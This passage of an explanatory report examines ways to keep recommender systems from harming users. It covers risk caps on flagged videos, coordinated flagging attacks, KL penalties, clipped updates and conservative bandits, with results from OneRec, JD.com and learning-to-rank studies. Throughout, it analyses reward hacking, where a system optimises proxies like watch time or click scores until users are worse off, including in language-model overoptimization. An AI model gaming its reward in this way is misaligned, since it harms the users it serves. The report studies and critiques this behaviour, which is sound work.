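De Toni and colleagues tested the method on 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than three million interactions, with 20 videos in each list. Whatever percentage reduction in flagged videos they requested, the average reduction over ten runs was at least that large. The weakness in the monotonicity argument therefore caused no visible shortfall on this dataset.

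nDCG measures ranking quality from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant items are at the top. Filtering without refilling reduced nDCG sharply as the target became stricter. Refilling kept nDCG higher but reduced novelty. Recall, the share of relevant videos that made it into the list, fell under both approaches. To eliminate unwanted videos entirely, the system had to remove or replace every video in the list.

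The guarantee does not require an accurate risk score, but a poor score means removing more good videos to reach the same target. Scores from models trained on both positive and negative feedback required more replacements than scores from models that ignored flags, probably because flags were too rare to learn from. Cai and colleagues had similar trouble with rare responses.

The experiment replayed logged behaviour, so it could count flags only on videos that users had already seen, whereas a live system would also recommend new ones.

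### What the cap covers

The cap applies to an average over users, and some will see far more unwanted videos than the target allows. De Toni and colleagues found that users who flagged videos often disproportionately influenced the shared threshold. As a result, users who seldom flagged anything got a larger reduction in unwanted videos than the operator had asked for, but also had more videos removed or repeated.

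The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An operator has only one calibration set at a time, and the limit may not hold for that set. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the rule to set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

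The cap counts only the items that users flag, and people may not flag content that is bad for them if it holds their attention. In the invented feed, for example, they might flag harmful items but not outrage. The cap would then work like the earlier 1% limit on harmful items, and outrage would fill most of the feed.

The guarantee also requires new users and their lists to resemble the calibration data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this condition may not hold in practice, and extends the method to cases where it doesn't. Applying a new threshold in a recommender violates the condition, because the calibration records describe how people responded to feeds that the logging policy chose. Under the new threshold, people see different videos and more repeats, and may change what they flag. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated changed what users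 clicked on, and a real one could change what they object to. Recalibrating regularly helps, but each new calibration set records how people reacted to the previous threshold.

Small shifts between calibration and use matter because flags are so rare. About 85% of the KuaiRand users flagged less than 0.3% of what they watched. Even if no outcome's probability changes by more than half a percentage point, the flagged share can exceed its target by half a point, which is more than the entire share those users flagged.

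### Coordinated flagging

A shared threshold also lets a small group of users affect everyone else's feed. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) uses KuaiRand to simulate groups that coordinate to misuse the "Not interested" button.

Their main theorem treats the target as a budget that the coordinated users partly consume. If K of the Q calibration users coordinate, and on average flag a share r_c of their lists, the cap for everyone else falls from α to

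α − K·r_c/(Q + 1)

For example, if 40 of 3,999 calibration users flag 10% of their lists, they use 0.1 percentage points of the budget. If α is 0.2%, that is half the budget, and the system has to halve the flagged share in everyone else's lists to compensate. The group can have this effect because ordinary users flag so little.

The other users therefore see fewer unwanted videos than the operator promised, provided the coordinated users flag a larger share of their lists than α. If the coordinated users flagged nothing, they would lower the average and so raise the cap, but a group of this size would raise it by only about 1% of its value.

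A coordinated 1% of users reduced the quality of recommendations for the others, measured by nDCG, by up to 20%. De Toni and colleagues calculate the loss by subtracting one score from the other, so this appears to mean a drop of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, which would be a proportional loss of more than 20%. The stricter threshold removed so many videos that repeats made up as much as 80% of some recommendation lists. An operator who monitored only the flagged share would have seen an improvement.

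That worst case requires access to the system's internal risk scores, which users normally cannot see. Groups that relied on public information did little damage unless their members flagged around a tenth of what they saw. Few ordinary users flag nearly that much, so a platform would have a reasonable chance of spotting these groups.

A few sincere users who flag many items could have a similar effect. People also press "Not interested" when they are bored with repetition. In this system, those presses would tighten the filter and produce still more repeats.

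The simulated groups could not suppress a chosen category of content. When they flagged videos with a particular tag, those videos were about as common in other people's lists as when the groups flagged the same number of videos at random. The threshold depends on how many videos in a list draw flags, whatever their subject. However, the simulation recalculated the threshold without retraining the underlying models. Deployed recommenders also retrain on their logs, so a campaign against a creator might still succeed by lowering the scores of that creator's videos.

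Even without an attack, the risk model gave different scores to two categories that users flagged at similar rates of roughly 0.2%. With a target of halving unwanted content, one category appeared nearly 30% less often, while the other appeared almost as often as before.

### A threshold for each user

The follow-up proposes calibrating each user's threshold from their own history, so that a flag changes only the feed of the person who made it. Under the strongest attack, this improved nDCG by up to 0.3 compared with the shared threshold and cut repeats by about 99%. The system still met its targets, and it filtered or replaced only about 1.5 videos per list on average.

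Individual thresholds require a lot of data from each person. The rule's adjustment adds 1/(n+1) for n calibration records, so a user with 99 records cannot have a target below 1%, and nearly everyone already flags less than that. If the operator sets a lower target, the rule uses its strictest threshold. New users have no records, so De Toni and colleagues suggest starting them with a preset risk tolerance, or with that of similar or socially connected users, and adjusting it as they give feedback.

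Under a shared threshold, people who never flag anything still get some protection from other people's flags. They lose it if each user's threshold is based only on that user's own history, because there is then nothing for the rule to limit and their feed goes unfiltered. In KuaiRand, about 71% of users flagged nothing all month.

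## Penalising distance from the previous policy

Harm floors and caps on flagged items protect users only from content that a person or system has labelled as bad. A penalty for distance from the base policy needs no such labels, because it applies to every departure from that policy, whatever the content.

### The objective and its solution

For a user in a given situation, the new policy π maximises

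J(π, R̃) − β·KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL(π ‖ π_base) is the sum over all items a of π(a)·log(π(a)/π_base(a)), and β, which is above zero, is the price of one unit of divergence.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, set out the standard derivation. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they attach a multiplier μ to that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

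R̃(a) − β·(log(π(a)/π_base(a)) + 1) − μ = 0

Rearranged, log(π(a)/π_base(a)) equals R̃(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every item. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the best policy:

π*(a) = π_base(a)·exp(R̃(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result has the same form as the formula for Kuaishou's two-stage method, with β in place of λ. If one item's reward exceeds another's by β, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.72. An item that the base policy never shows stays at zero.

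### The penalty in the invented feed

| β | KL | Dull | Good | Outrage | Harmful | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base policy) | 0 | 40% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 1.04 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 24.7% | 59.1% | 13.7% | 2.5% | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 13.6% | 62.3% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 3.0% | 51.3% | 25.1% | 20.6% | 1.89 | −0.39 |
| Near zero | 4.61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | −5 |

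At β = 2, good items replace many of the dull ones and true value rises slightly. At β = 1, the share of good items has almost stopped growing while the harmful share has more than doubled again. True value peaks at about 0.70 when β is about 2.6. Once β falls below about 1.35, true value is lower than under the base policy, so the system is hacking its reward despite the penalty.

The formula explains the shape of this curve. As 1/β increases, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true value under the current policy. At the start, the current policy is the base policy, so the covariance is positive whenever the correlation r is. A small enough step therefore always improves true value if the proxy passes Laidlaw and colleagues' test. But the positive correlation in this feed depends on the dull items, and as the policy shows fewer of them, the covariance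 falls to zero and then turns negative.

Choosing β means deciding how far to trust the proxy, which the formula can't determine. If harmful items were worth −1 to users instead of −5, the first seven columns of the table would stay the same, but the best β would be about 1.4 instead of 2.6. An engineer needs some measurement of true value to know which case applies. The right β also depends on the reward's units. If a team switches from minutes watched to seconds watched, it must multiply β by 60 to get the same policy.

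The operator can instead set a budget, KL(π ‖ π_base) ≤ ε, and use a multiplier to find the matching β, as with a cap on harm. A budget of 0.06 selects the policy that β = 2 gives here, whatever units the reward is measured in. But the operator still needs knowledge of true value to choose 0.06 over 0.81.

KL divergence also measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. Removing only the dull items raises true value to about 1.09 and gives a divergence of 0.51. At the same divergence, the policy that maximises proxy reward has a true value of about 0.13. The optimiser selects this second policy because its proxy reward is about 1.7, compared with 1.6 for the first.

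### The rise and fall in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and optimised language models against the proxies. They plotted the large model's score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With reinforcement learning, the score rose to a peak and then fell, following the curve d·(a − b·log d), where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. In their runs, a KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at a given distance compared with stopping training early. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. An operator cannot take the right distance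 from either paper's curves, because fitting the constants requires a trusted score for the operator's own system.

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence between proxy and outcome in a recommender at the online retailer JD.com. The generative recommender gives each product a short code and trains a neural network to write out the code of the product to recommend. The researchers rewarded the network for recommending products that the platform's click-prediction model scored highly. For lists of ten products, the average predicted score rose from 0.198 to 0.216, but the share of lists containing the product the user chose next fell from 11.01% to 10.39%. The rate of hallucinated products rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. A user's next choice is also an imperfect measure of value, but it is a useful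 check because the training did not reward it directly.

### Training on the log as a penalty

The exact penalty requires the base policy's probability for each item, which a platform may not have if its logs come from a mixture of old systems. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation*, avoid this problem by reversing the divergence. The reversed form, KL(π_base ‖ π), or forward KL, averages the log ratio over the base policy's choices, which are the ones in the log. Minimising it is the same as maximising the log probability that the new policy gives to the logged items, which is ordinary supervised training and needs only the logs.

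Reversing the divergence changes which departures are penalised most. Suppose a new policy in the invented feed raises harmful items from 1% to 50% and shrinks everything else in proportion. The divergence is 1.61 in the original direction but only 0.64 in the forward direction, because 1% of the base policy's choices are harmful. Dropping dull items completely, which would greatly improve the feed, makes forward KL infinite. Forward KL is therefore better at stopping a policy from abandoning old items than at stopping it from flooding the feed with rare ones.

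Xiao and Wang tested several penalties on two public sets of shopping logs. On one of them, reinforcement learning without a penalty put the user's next item in its top five 23.4% of the time, compared with 28.8% for supervised training alone. Adding a forward KL penalty raised the figure to 32.0%, and reverse KL raised it to 30.8%. Automatically adjusting the penalty weight β to hold the forward divergence at a set limit worked better overall than the fixed values they tried. The test measures agreement with logged behaviour, so it favours policies that stay close to the log. None of the policies was deployed.

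They also point out that penalising each recommendation separately can miss later drift. A recommendation may be close to the old policy's choice and still lead the user into situations where the two policies differ more. Their best method, at 32.7%, also penalised the policy for its predicted later departures.

### Clipped updates

Engineers often train generative recommenders with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each user, the system generates a group of candidates and a reward model scores them. A candidate's advantage A is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's average. If w is the ratio of the candidate's new probability to its old one, training maximises the average of

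min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" holds w between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the objective gives no further credit for a high-scoring candidate once its probability has risen by 20%. However, the "old" policy here is usually a recent copy of the one in training, so a policy can take many small steps and end up far from where it began.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, found that the clip has no effect when a candidate scores below average but its probability has risen, because w·A is then the smaller of the two terms. The downward push on the candidate's probability grows with w, and a few such candidates can dominate an update.

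They compared methods on three datasets of Amazon reviews. With one of their two network designs, GRPO collapsed on all three datasets, with its hit rate falling more than two percentage points below its best. This happened even though training included a supervised loss, at a tenth of the weight, to guard against reward hacking. Their method, which limits the force in both directions, remained stable. These collapses are training failures that any engineer watching the hit rate would notice, but a policy that drifts steadily towards engaging but worthless items could stay within the clip's limit at every step.

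*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source generative recommender, combines the two kinds of limit by using both the clip and an explicit KL penalty relative to a reference model.

### A budget applied when recommending

Yang and colleagues apply the penalty after training. They leave the recommender unchanged and train a separate model to predict the reward. As the recommender writes an item's code, the system scores each possible next piece by

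log P(j) + R(j)/β

where P(j) is the recommender's own probability for piece j and R(j) is the predicted reward. This is the logarithm of the earlier solution without Z, which does not affect the order. They also show that the penalty is equivalent to a KL budget. An operator who notices a problem can raise β without retraining the recommender.

On two public datasets, recommendations matched users' actual choices best at a moderate β. The choice of reward also mattered in tests on data from Kuaishou's live-streaming service. When the team used the predicted chance that a viewer would send a gift as the reward, the predicted gift rate rose by 5.66% and the predicted click rate fell by 0.62%.

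In a two-week live test guided by clicks, the click-through rate rose by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689%. Yang and colleagues describe their target as business value, and they report no survey or other measure closer to users' interests. The test is good evidence that the method raises the chosen reward in production, but it does not show whether this β prevented reward hacking.

The budget also limits changes in probabilities, while users see the results of a system that keeps the highest-scoring codes. A tiny change in score can swap two items and move most of the attention from one to the other. Measuring divergence in exposure would track that shift directly.

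### OneRec without the KL penalty

Kuaishou's short-video feeds provide the most detailed production evidence. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative recommender that handled about 25% of requests in the company's main app and its Lite version. The engineers removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning because they considered the model's supervised training on logged recommendations enough to keep it stable.

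Supervised training on the log is a forward KL penalty, so OneRec kept a form of this penalty. But the engineers discard the half of logged sessions with the shortest play duration, so the model stays close to a version of past behaviour that already favours watch time. OneRec's own recommendations also enter the log as it serves more traffic, so the base policy changes as OneRec does.

Despite the supervised training, more than half of the codes the model generated matched no video after the engineers added reinforcement learning. They think the updates that make low-scoring videos less likely also concentrate probability on the current favourite, leaving many real codes as unlikely as meaningless ones. A separate reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%. A drift towards worse videos would be much harder to notice than invalid codes, which engineers can detect automatically.

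To study reinforcement learning on its own, the team rewarded only view-through, the predicted probability that the user will watch a video. In most settings, watch time was 5% to 6% higher than under Kuaishou's older system, and users viewed 13% to 15% fewer videos. In one setting, this works out to about 23% more time per video. Users may have preferred fewer, longer views, but the *OneRec Technical Report* warns that the gain in watch time does not necessarily mean better recommendations.

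Reinforcement learning caused little of this change:

| Candidates generated | Training | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Without reinforcement learning | +1.62% | −4.18% |
| 32 | With reinforcement learning | +3.17% | −9.87% |
| 128 | Without reinforcement learning | +4.61% | −12.75% |
| 128 | With reinforcement learning | +5.22% | −15.06% |
| 512 | Without reinforcement learning | +6.32% | −15.54% |
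| 512 | With reinforcement learning | +5.88% | −13.88% |

The number of candidates mattered more, probably because the system picks from its candidates by predicted reward, so a larger pool lets it optimise harder without further training. If so, a penalty that applies only during training would not reduce this source of drift.

The engineers do report what they call "slight reward hacking". Compared with training on candidates from the fixed, pre-trained model, training on candidates from the current policy raised predicted view-through by a further 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%, less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as statistically significant. Almost none of the proxy gain carried over to the live system, but this falls short of reward hacking as defined here, because nothing shows that users ended up worse off than under the base policy.

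A broader reward removed the trade-off between watch time and views. The team trained a network on many kinds of user response, including likes and viewing, to produce one score for each user and video. Rewarding that score raised watch time by 0.21% and views by 0.17% in the main app, compared with OneRec without this reward. These gains are much smaller than the 5% figure, but they are measured against a different baseline.

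Other trade-offs remained in a week-long test against the older system, where the generative model alone raised views by 1.98% but reduced likes by 2.00% and follows by 2.88%. All the reported measures rose when the team also used the reward model to choose among the generative model's outputs.

### Content farms and a second penalty

OneRec also gave more exposure to viral content farms (accounts that mostly republish and clip other people's videos) unless engineers filtered its output. The model had learned largely from the logs of an older system, so staying close to those logs was evidently not enough to stop their exposure from rising.

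The engineers responded by changing the reward. They set a target share f for such videos and multiplied the videos' scores by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever the actual share exceeded f. Exposure to these videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady.

This is a demotion that switches on at a cap, and like other fixed penalties it cannot guarantee that the share will return to f. The *OneRec Technical Report* does not give f, the factor or the size of the original increase, so it is unclear how much of the problem the change solved. Still, the case shows that once an operator has noticed a drift, it can correct it with little effort.

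### User feedback in place of a reward model

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) identifies the reward model as a weakness, since a policy can learn to exploit the model's biases. OneRec-V2 therefore bases rewards on observed behaviour, comparing how long a user played a video with how long the same user played past videos of similar length. This removes the automatic advantage of long videos. The top quarter of videos in each training batch on this measure earn +1, any video the user marks with a "dislike" earns −1, and the rest earn nothing.

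The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* says that rewards based on user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking". This is partly right, because recorded play time shows what somebody did and so avoids the risk of a reward model overrating a video that nobody would watch. But play time is still a proxy, and a person who keeps watching something upsetting or regrettable can generate a score of +1. Dislikes are unlikely to correct this. If they are as rare here as "hate" feedback is in KuaiRand, positive examples outnumber negative ones by about 500 to one.

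The live tests support this more cautious reading. The team first trained with the new reward using only videos that the older system had recommended. It then added OneRec's own recommendations, keeping the total number of examples about the same. The figures for the main app are relative to the first version of OneRec:

| Training examples | Watch time | Videos viewed | Comments | Forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
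| Older system only | +1.054% | −0.901% | −4.982% | −2.162% |
| OneRec's included | +0.648% | +0.716% | +6.392% | +3.426% |

With user feedback as the reward, the policy could still increase watch time at the expense of other user responses. Both tests used the same reward, so the improvement came from the examples. One possible reason is that feedback on the system's own choices corrects it where it has moved away from the old policy, and the older system's logs cover those cases poorly.

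The older examples also weaken any limit based on probability ratios. The engineers could not recover the older system's probabilities, so they used the new model's current ones instead. The ratio for these examples is therefore always 1, and clipping it would have no effect, however far the model had moved.

A direct comparison showed no clear advantage for user feedback. Time spent in the main app rose by 0.299% with user feedback and 0.269% with the reward model, a difference well below Kuaishou's threshold for significance. Comments rose by 0.944% with user feedback and 15.472% with the reward model. More comments do not necessarily mean happier users, as Facebook found, but none of these figures shows that user feedback prevented reward hacking. The two rewards favoured different behaviour, and neither test measured satisfaction directly.

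### Using the reward only where it seems reliable

With a single β, the system relies on the reward model equally for every recommendation, although the model may be accurate for popular items and poor for rare ones. Xu and colleagues tested JD.com's click predictor on individual cases by reordering the recommender's candidates by predicted reward and recording how far the user's actual choice moved. On average, the choice rose by only 0.48 of a place with 50 candidates and fell by 0.28 of a place with 128.

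The AdaGRPO method always trains on the log and adds the reward only when a case passes two checks. First, the recommender must have ranked the user's actual choice outside the top third of its candidates, which suggests it needs improvement on that case. Second, the click predictor must rank that choice in the top third and put five items generated for other users near the bottom.

Only 11.6% of cases passed both checks. In those cases the predictor moved the actual choice up by an average of 23 places, but this figure is weak evidence of reliability, because the checks select cases in which the predictor ranks the choice higher than the recommender does. The results after training are more informative:

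| Method | Average predicted click score | Next choice in top ten | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.198 | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Reward only | 0.216 | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Log plus reward in every case | 0.239 | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO | not compared here | 11.63% | 0.27% |

Training on the log stopped the fall in accuracy, but applying the reward everywhere still brought almost no improvement over the log alone. In a live trial in the first half of March, page views, click-through rate and time spent likewise showed no statistically significant change, despite the higher predicted scores.

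Xu and colleagues tested AdaGRPO live from March 24 to 31. Their main measure of page views rose by 0.43%, the click-through rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. The two trials ran in different weeks against different control systems, so they do not establish how much better AdaGRPO is. Both trials also measured engagement, which the click predictor was built to forecast, so they give little information about whether shoppers were happy with what they bought.

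Xu and colleagues trained on about 175,000 sequences from a single week. When they used more data with standard GRPO, the recommender increasingly exploited flaws in the click predictor and accuracy dropped sharply. They say they are still working on a robust remedy, and they have not yet shown that AdaGRPO remains effective over longer training.

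## Safe updates for ranked lists learned from logged clicks

An item may get few clicks because people dislike it or because few people saw it. Engineers who train a ranker on its own logs have to distinguish these cases, and the standard correction produces very unreliable estimates for items that few people saw.

### One click that counts as a hundred

The correction starts from a simple model of how people click. A user clicks on an item if they look at it and find it relevant, and whether they look depends only on its position:

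P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(item is relevant)

An item's exposure is the share of users' attention that it receives from its positions in the rankings. Write ρ₀(d) for the exposure of item d under the logging policy and ρ(d) for its exposure under the new one. Inverse-propensity weighting estimates how many clicks per list the new policy would earn:

Û(π) = (1/N) · (sum of ρ(d)/ρ₀(d) over all clicks in N logged lists)

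If the click model is right, this estimate is correct on average, but it can be far off for any particular log.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 lists. Video A was always at the top, where everybody looks, and got 200 clicks, so its estimated relevance is 20%. Video B was usually so far down that only 1% of users looked at it. To make up for this, each click on B counts as a hundred. One click would give B an estimated relevance of 10%, and three would give it 30%, which would make B look better than A.

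If B's true relevance is 10%, the chance of three or more clicks is about 8%. But if the pool holds 50 videos like B, the chance that at least one of them looks better than A is about 98%. A ranker that sorts by estimated relevance would then put that video at the top for everyone because of three clicks.

### Measuring distance in exposure

The KL penalty described earlier could keep the new policy close to the old one, but it works poorly when each choice is a whole list. Ten videos can fill five slots in 30,240 ways, so most lists appear in the log rarely or never. Comparing whole lists also treats two fixed rankings as completely different even if they differ only in the last two places.

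Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, compare the exposure of individual items instead. They scale each policy's exposures to add up to 1, giving ρ′ and ρ₀′, and compute

d₂ = sum over items of ρ′(d)² / ρ₀′(d)

d₂ equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared ratios, so it penalises large increases in the exposure of rarely seen items much more than KL divergence does. In the simulations, the probability that a user looks at a position is 1 divided by the square of its rank. With those probabilities, d₂ is 1 for an unchanged list, 1.01 after the fourth and fifth items are swapped, and 17.4 after the first and fifth are swapped.

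Their method maximises a cautious estimate of the new policy's clicks. They show that the variance of Û is at most Z·d₂/N, where Z is the total exposure in one list. A standard inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

U(π) ≥ Û(π) − √( (Z/N) · ((1 − δ)/δ) · d₂ )

where U(π) is the true expected number of clicks per list. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the policy can move further from the old one as the log grows. If every user gets the same five videos and δ is 0.05, a swap has to promise the following gain before the method will make it:

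| Logged lists | Gain needed to swap first and fifth | Gain needed to swap fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.84 clicks per list | 0.0019 |
| 40,000 | 0.084 | 0.0002 |
| 4 million | 0.0084 | 0.00002 |

The true gain from swapping the first and fifth items cannot exceed 0.96 clicks, so with 400 lists the method will make that swap only on extreme evidence.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a log that contains a single click. Without a penalty, the optimiser puts the clicked document first. A penalty based on whole rankings keeps the old list 90% of the time and the risky one the other 10%. The exposure penalty produces one list that mostly follows the old order but places the clicked document slightly higher.

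With 400 lists, the formal guarantee still allows the new policy to earn about 0.26 fewer clicks per list than the log's average, because even an unchanged policy has a d₂ of 1. The inequality also assumes that the policy was chosen before anyone saw the data, but the optimiser chooses it afterwards and can pick one whose estimate is too high by chance, as it did with video B. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

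### Results on simulated clicks

Gupta and colleagues used three public collections of search queries, Yahoo! Webscope, MSLR-WEB30k and Istella, in which people had graded each document's relevance. They trained a "production" ranker on 3% of the grades and simulated users clicking on its top five results. The clicks were very noisy, because a user who looked at a document clicked on it 20% of the time if it was irrelevant and only 30% if it had the highest grade.

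These are the nDCG scores after 400 logged interactions, measured against the human grades:

| Method | Yahoo! | MSLR-WEB30k | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production ranker | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| Exposure weighting, no penalty | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| Whole-ranking weighting and penalty | 0.617 | 0.359 | 0.449 |
| Exposure weighting and penalty | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |

Without the penalty, the new ranker needed about 1,100 interactions to match the production ranker on Yahoo! and about 10,000 on the other two datasets, compared with between 125 and 400 with the penalty. The penalty made little difference in the long run, as the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.001 after a billion interactions.

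Even the penalised ranker did worse than production at the start, because it had to estimate the production ranker's behaviour from the log. The simulated users also clicked exactly as the method assumes, so this experiment cannot show what happens when the click model is wrong.

### Clipping each item's exposure

*Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024), by the same team, addresses that problem. It first extends the exposure penalty to doubly robust estimation, in which a model predicts each item's relevance and weighted clicks correct the model's errors. It also adds "trust bias" to the click model, which is the tendency to click on top results even when they are irrelevant. This safe doubly robust method still relies on the click model being right.

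Their second method, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), does not. Let x be the ratio of an item's exposure under the new policy to its exposure under the old one, and let r be the value the item is estimated to have contributed under the old ranking. PRPO maximises the sum over items of

- min(x, ε₊)·r if r is zero or positive
- max(x, ε₋)·r if r is negative

With a range of 0.5 to 2, promoting an item that seems good brings no further benefit once its exposure has doubled, and neither does demoting an item that seems bad once its exposure has halved.

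After three lucky clicks, video B has an estimated relevance of 30%. At 1% exposure, it contributes 0.003 clicks per list. Without clipping, moving it to the top would appear to bring in 0.3 clicks, more than the 0.2 from video A. Clipping caps B's credit at 0.006 but still counts the full loss from moving A down, so A stays where it is.

The ratio x depends only on the item's positions in the old and new rankings. A wrong click model can corrupt r and move an item in the wrong direction, but it cannot create a reward for moving it past the limit. An item's exposure may still leave the range if other items displace it, because PRPO removes the incentive for large moves but does not forbid them.

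As with the clip in GRPO, small steps can add up. Six updates that each double an item's exposure would raise it from 1% to 64%.

Gupta and colleagues prove that for any tolerated change in performance, some clipping range keeps the actual change within that amount. Their proof sets both limits of the range to 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The proof is valid, but an operator can't use it to estimate the risk of a more useful range.

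The invented feed gives a rough idea of how clipping performs, if we treat each kind of item's share as its exposure. With an upper limit of 2, raising a kind's share beyond twice its starting share doesn't increase the clipped objective. The best feed for that objective is then 80% good, 18% outrage and 2% harmful. Its true value is 1.01, well above the base policy's 0.655 and the best result under a KL penalty, about 0.70. Clipping works well here because harmful items start at 1% of the feed. Reward hacking begins once the limit passes about 3.4, and at a limit of 10 the feed is 90% outrage and 10% harmful, with a true value of −0.95.

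### When more clicks make things worse

When clicks followed the assumed model, the plain doubly robust method did much worse than production until it had about 100,000 interactions. Safe doubly robust and PRPO both matched production within about 500 interactions and eventually reached the same final quality as the plain method. For the safe doubly robust run, Gupta and colleagues set δ to 0.95, so the formal bound held with a guaranteed probability of only 5%. Stricter settings made no noticeable difference below 100,000 interactions.

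They then reversed the clicks, so that an adversarial user clicked with probability 1 − p on a result that a normal user would click with probability p, and so tended to choose irrelevant documents. The safe doubly robust method became unsafe. Its ranking quality kept falling as data accumulated, even with δ at 0.01, because the penalty shrinks as N grows whether or not the model's assumptions about clicks hold.

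With PRPO's range fixed, the damage stayed limited. When both limits were 1, quality did not drop below production after about 400 queries. Wider ranges, up to 0.25–4, led to maximum drops of about 12% on Yahoo!, 10% on MSLR-WEB30k and 20% on Istella. A shorter account, *Proximal Ranking Policy Optimization for Practical Safety in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024), reports that PRPO's losses seemed to stabilise after a million interactions.

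Users rarely click on the opposite of what they want, as they do in the adversarial test, but that test is still closer to reward hacking than the ordinary one. A penalty that fades as data accumulates suits random errors, because they shrink with more data. When people reliably click on posts that are bad for them, more data only makes the system's estimate of those clicks more precise.

PRPO has the same weakness if its range widens. In the ordinary tests, Gupta and colleagues widened the range with the data, setting the upper limit to N/100 and the lower limit to 100/N, where N is the number of interactions. PRPO could therefore reward up to a tenfold increase in an item's exposure after 1,000 interactions, and up to a ten-thousandfold increase after a million. It reached the best final quality with this widening range, but the adversarial tests in which it withstood misleading clicks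 used fixed ranges. An operator who distrusts the proxy should keep the range fixed and accept slower improvement.

### A minimum reward in every round

The methods so far learn from a finished log, but other systems learn while serving users, and their early experiments can cause losses. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

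A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one option and observes only that option's reward. The conservative version must satisfy, in every round t,

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀

where μ₀ is the expected reward of the default option and α is the tolerated loss, here 0.1. Each use of the default saves α·μ₀ towards future experiments. After nine uses, the company can try an option that might earn nothing, because nine default rewards are exactly 90% of ten.

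The algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the option that could plausibly be the best and tries it only if the total reward would stay above the minimum even on pessimistic estimates. Otherwise it uses the default. As evidence accumulates, the pessimistic estimates for good options rise, so the algorithm can use those options more often. An A/B test on 10% of traffic would also limit the loss to 10%, but it would keep most users on the default however well the alternative was doing.

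In the worst case, the extra reward lost to caution is inversely proportional to the tolerated loss α, so halving α doubles the extra reward lost. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to choices that depend on the user, with personalised advertising as its main example. In simulations with 100 options, the conservative algorithm never broke the constraint during the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained one broke it in a significant share of them, especially when α was small.

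Because the constraint applies to the running total, a system can offset later poor results with earlier good ones. If it earns 20% more reward than the default for 1,000 rounds, it can then earn nothing for 333 rounds and still meet a minimum of 90% of the default's total. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) prevents this by requiring the expected reward in each round to reach the minimum, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same rule.

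Neither rule prevents reward hacking when the reward is a proxy. In the invented feed, the base policy earns a proxy reward of 1.04 per round and a policy that shows only harmful items earns 3, so the harmful policy passes both tests in every round.

### Safe compared with production

In the doctoral thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) calls a new ranking policy safe if it performs better than the current production policy and unsafe if it performs worse. This standard is sensible for an engineer worried about a bad update, but it is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "safe".

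Performance here means clicks or relevance as graded by people. The grades are a useful check on clicks, but a page that promotes an eating disorder can be highly relevant to a search for that disorder. Updates are also compared with the production system, so if that system already recommends such pages, an update can keep recommending them and still count as safe.

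## When staying close to the old policy does not help

Keeping a recommender close to its old policy protects users only if the old policy was worth keeping and the distance measure captures the changes that hurt users. Either condition can fail even when engineers apply the distance penalty correctly.

### Rare items with extreme scores

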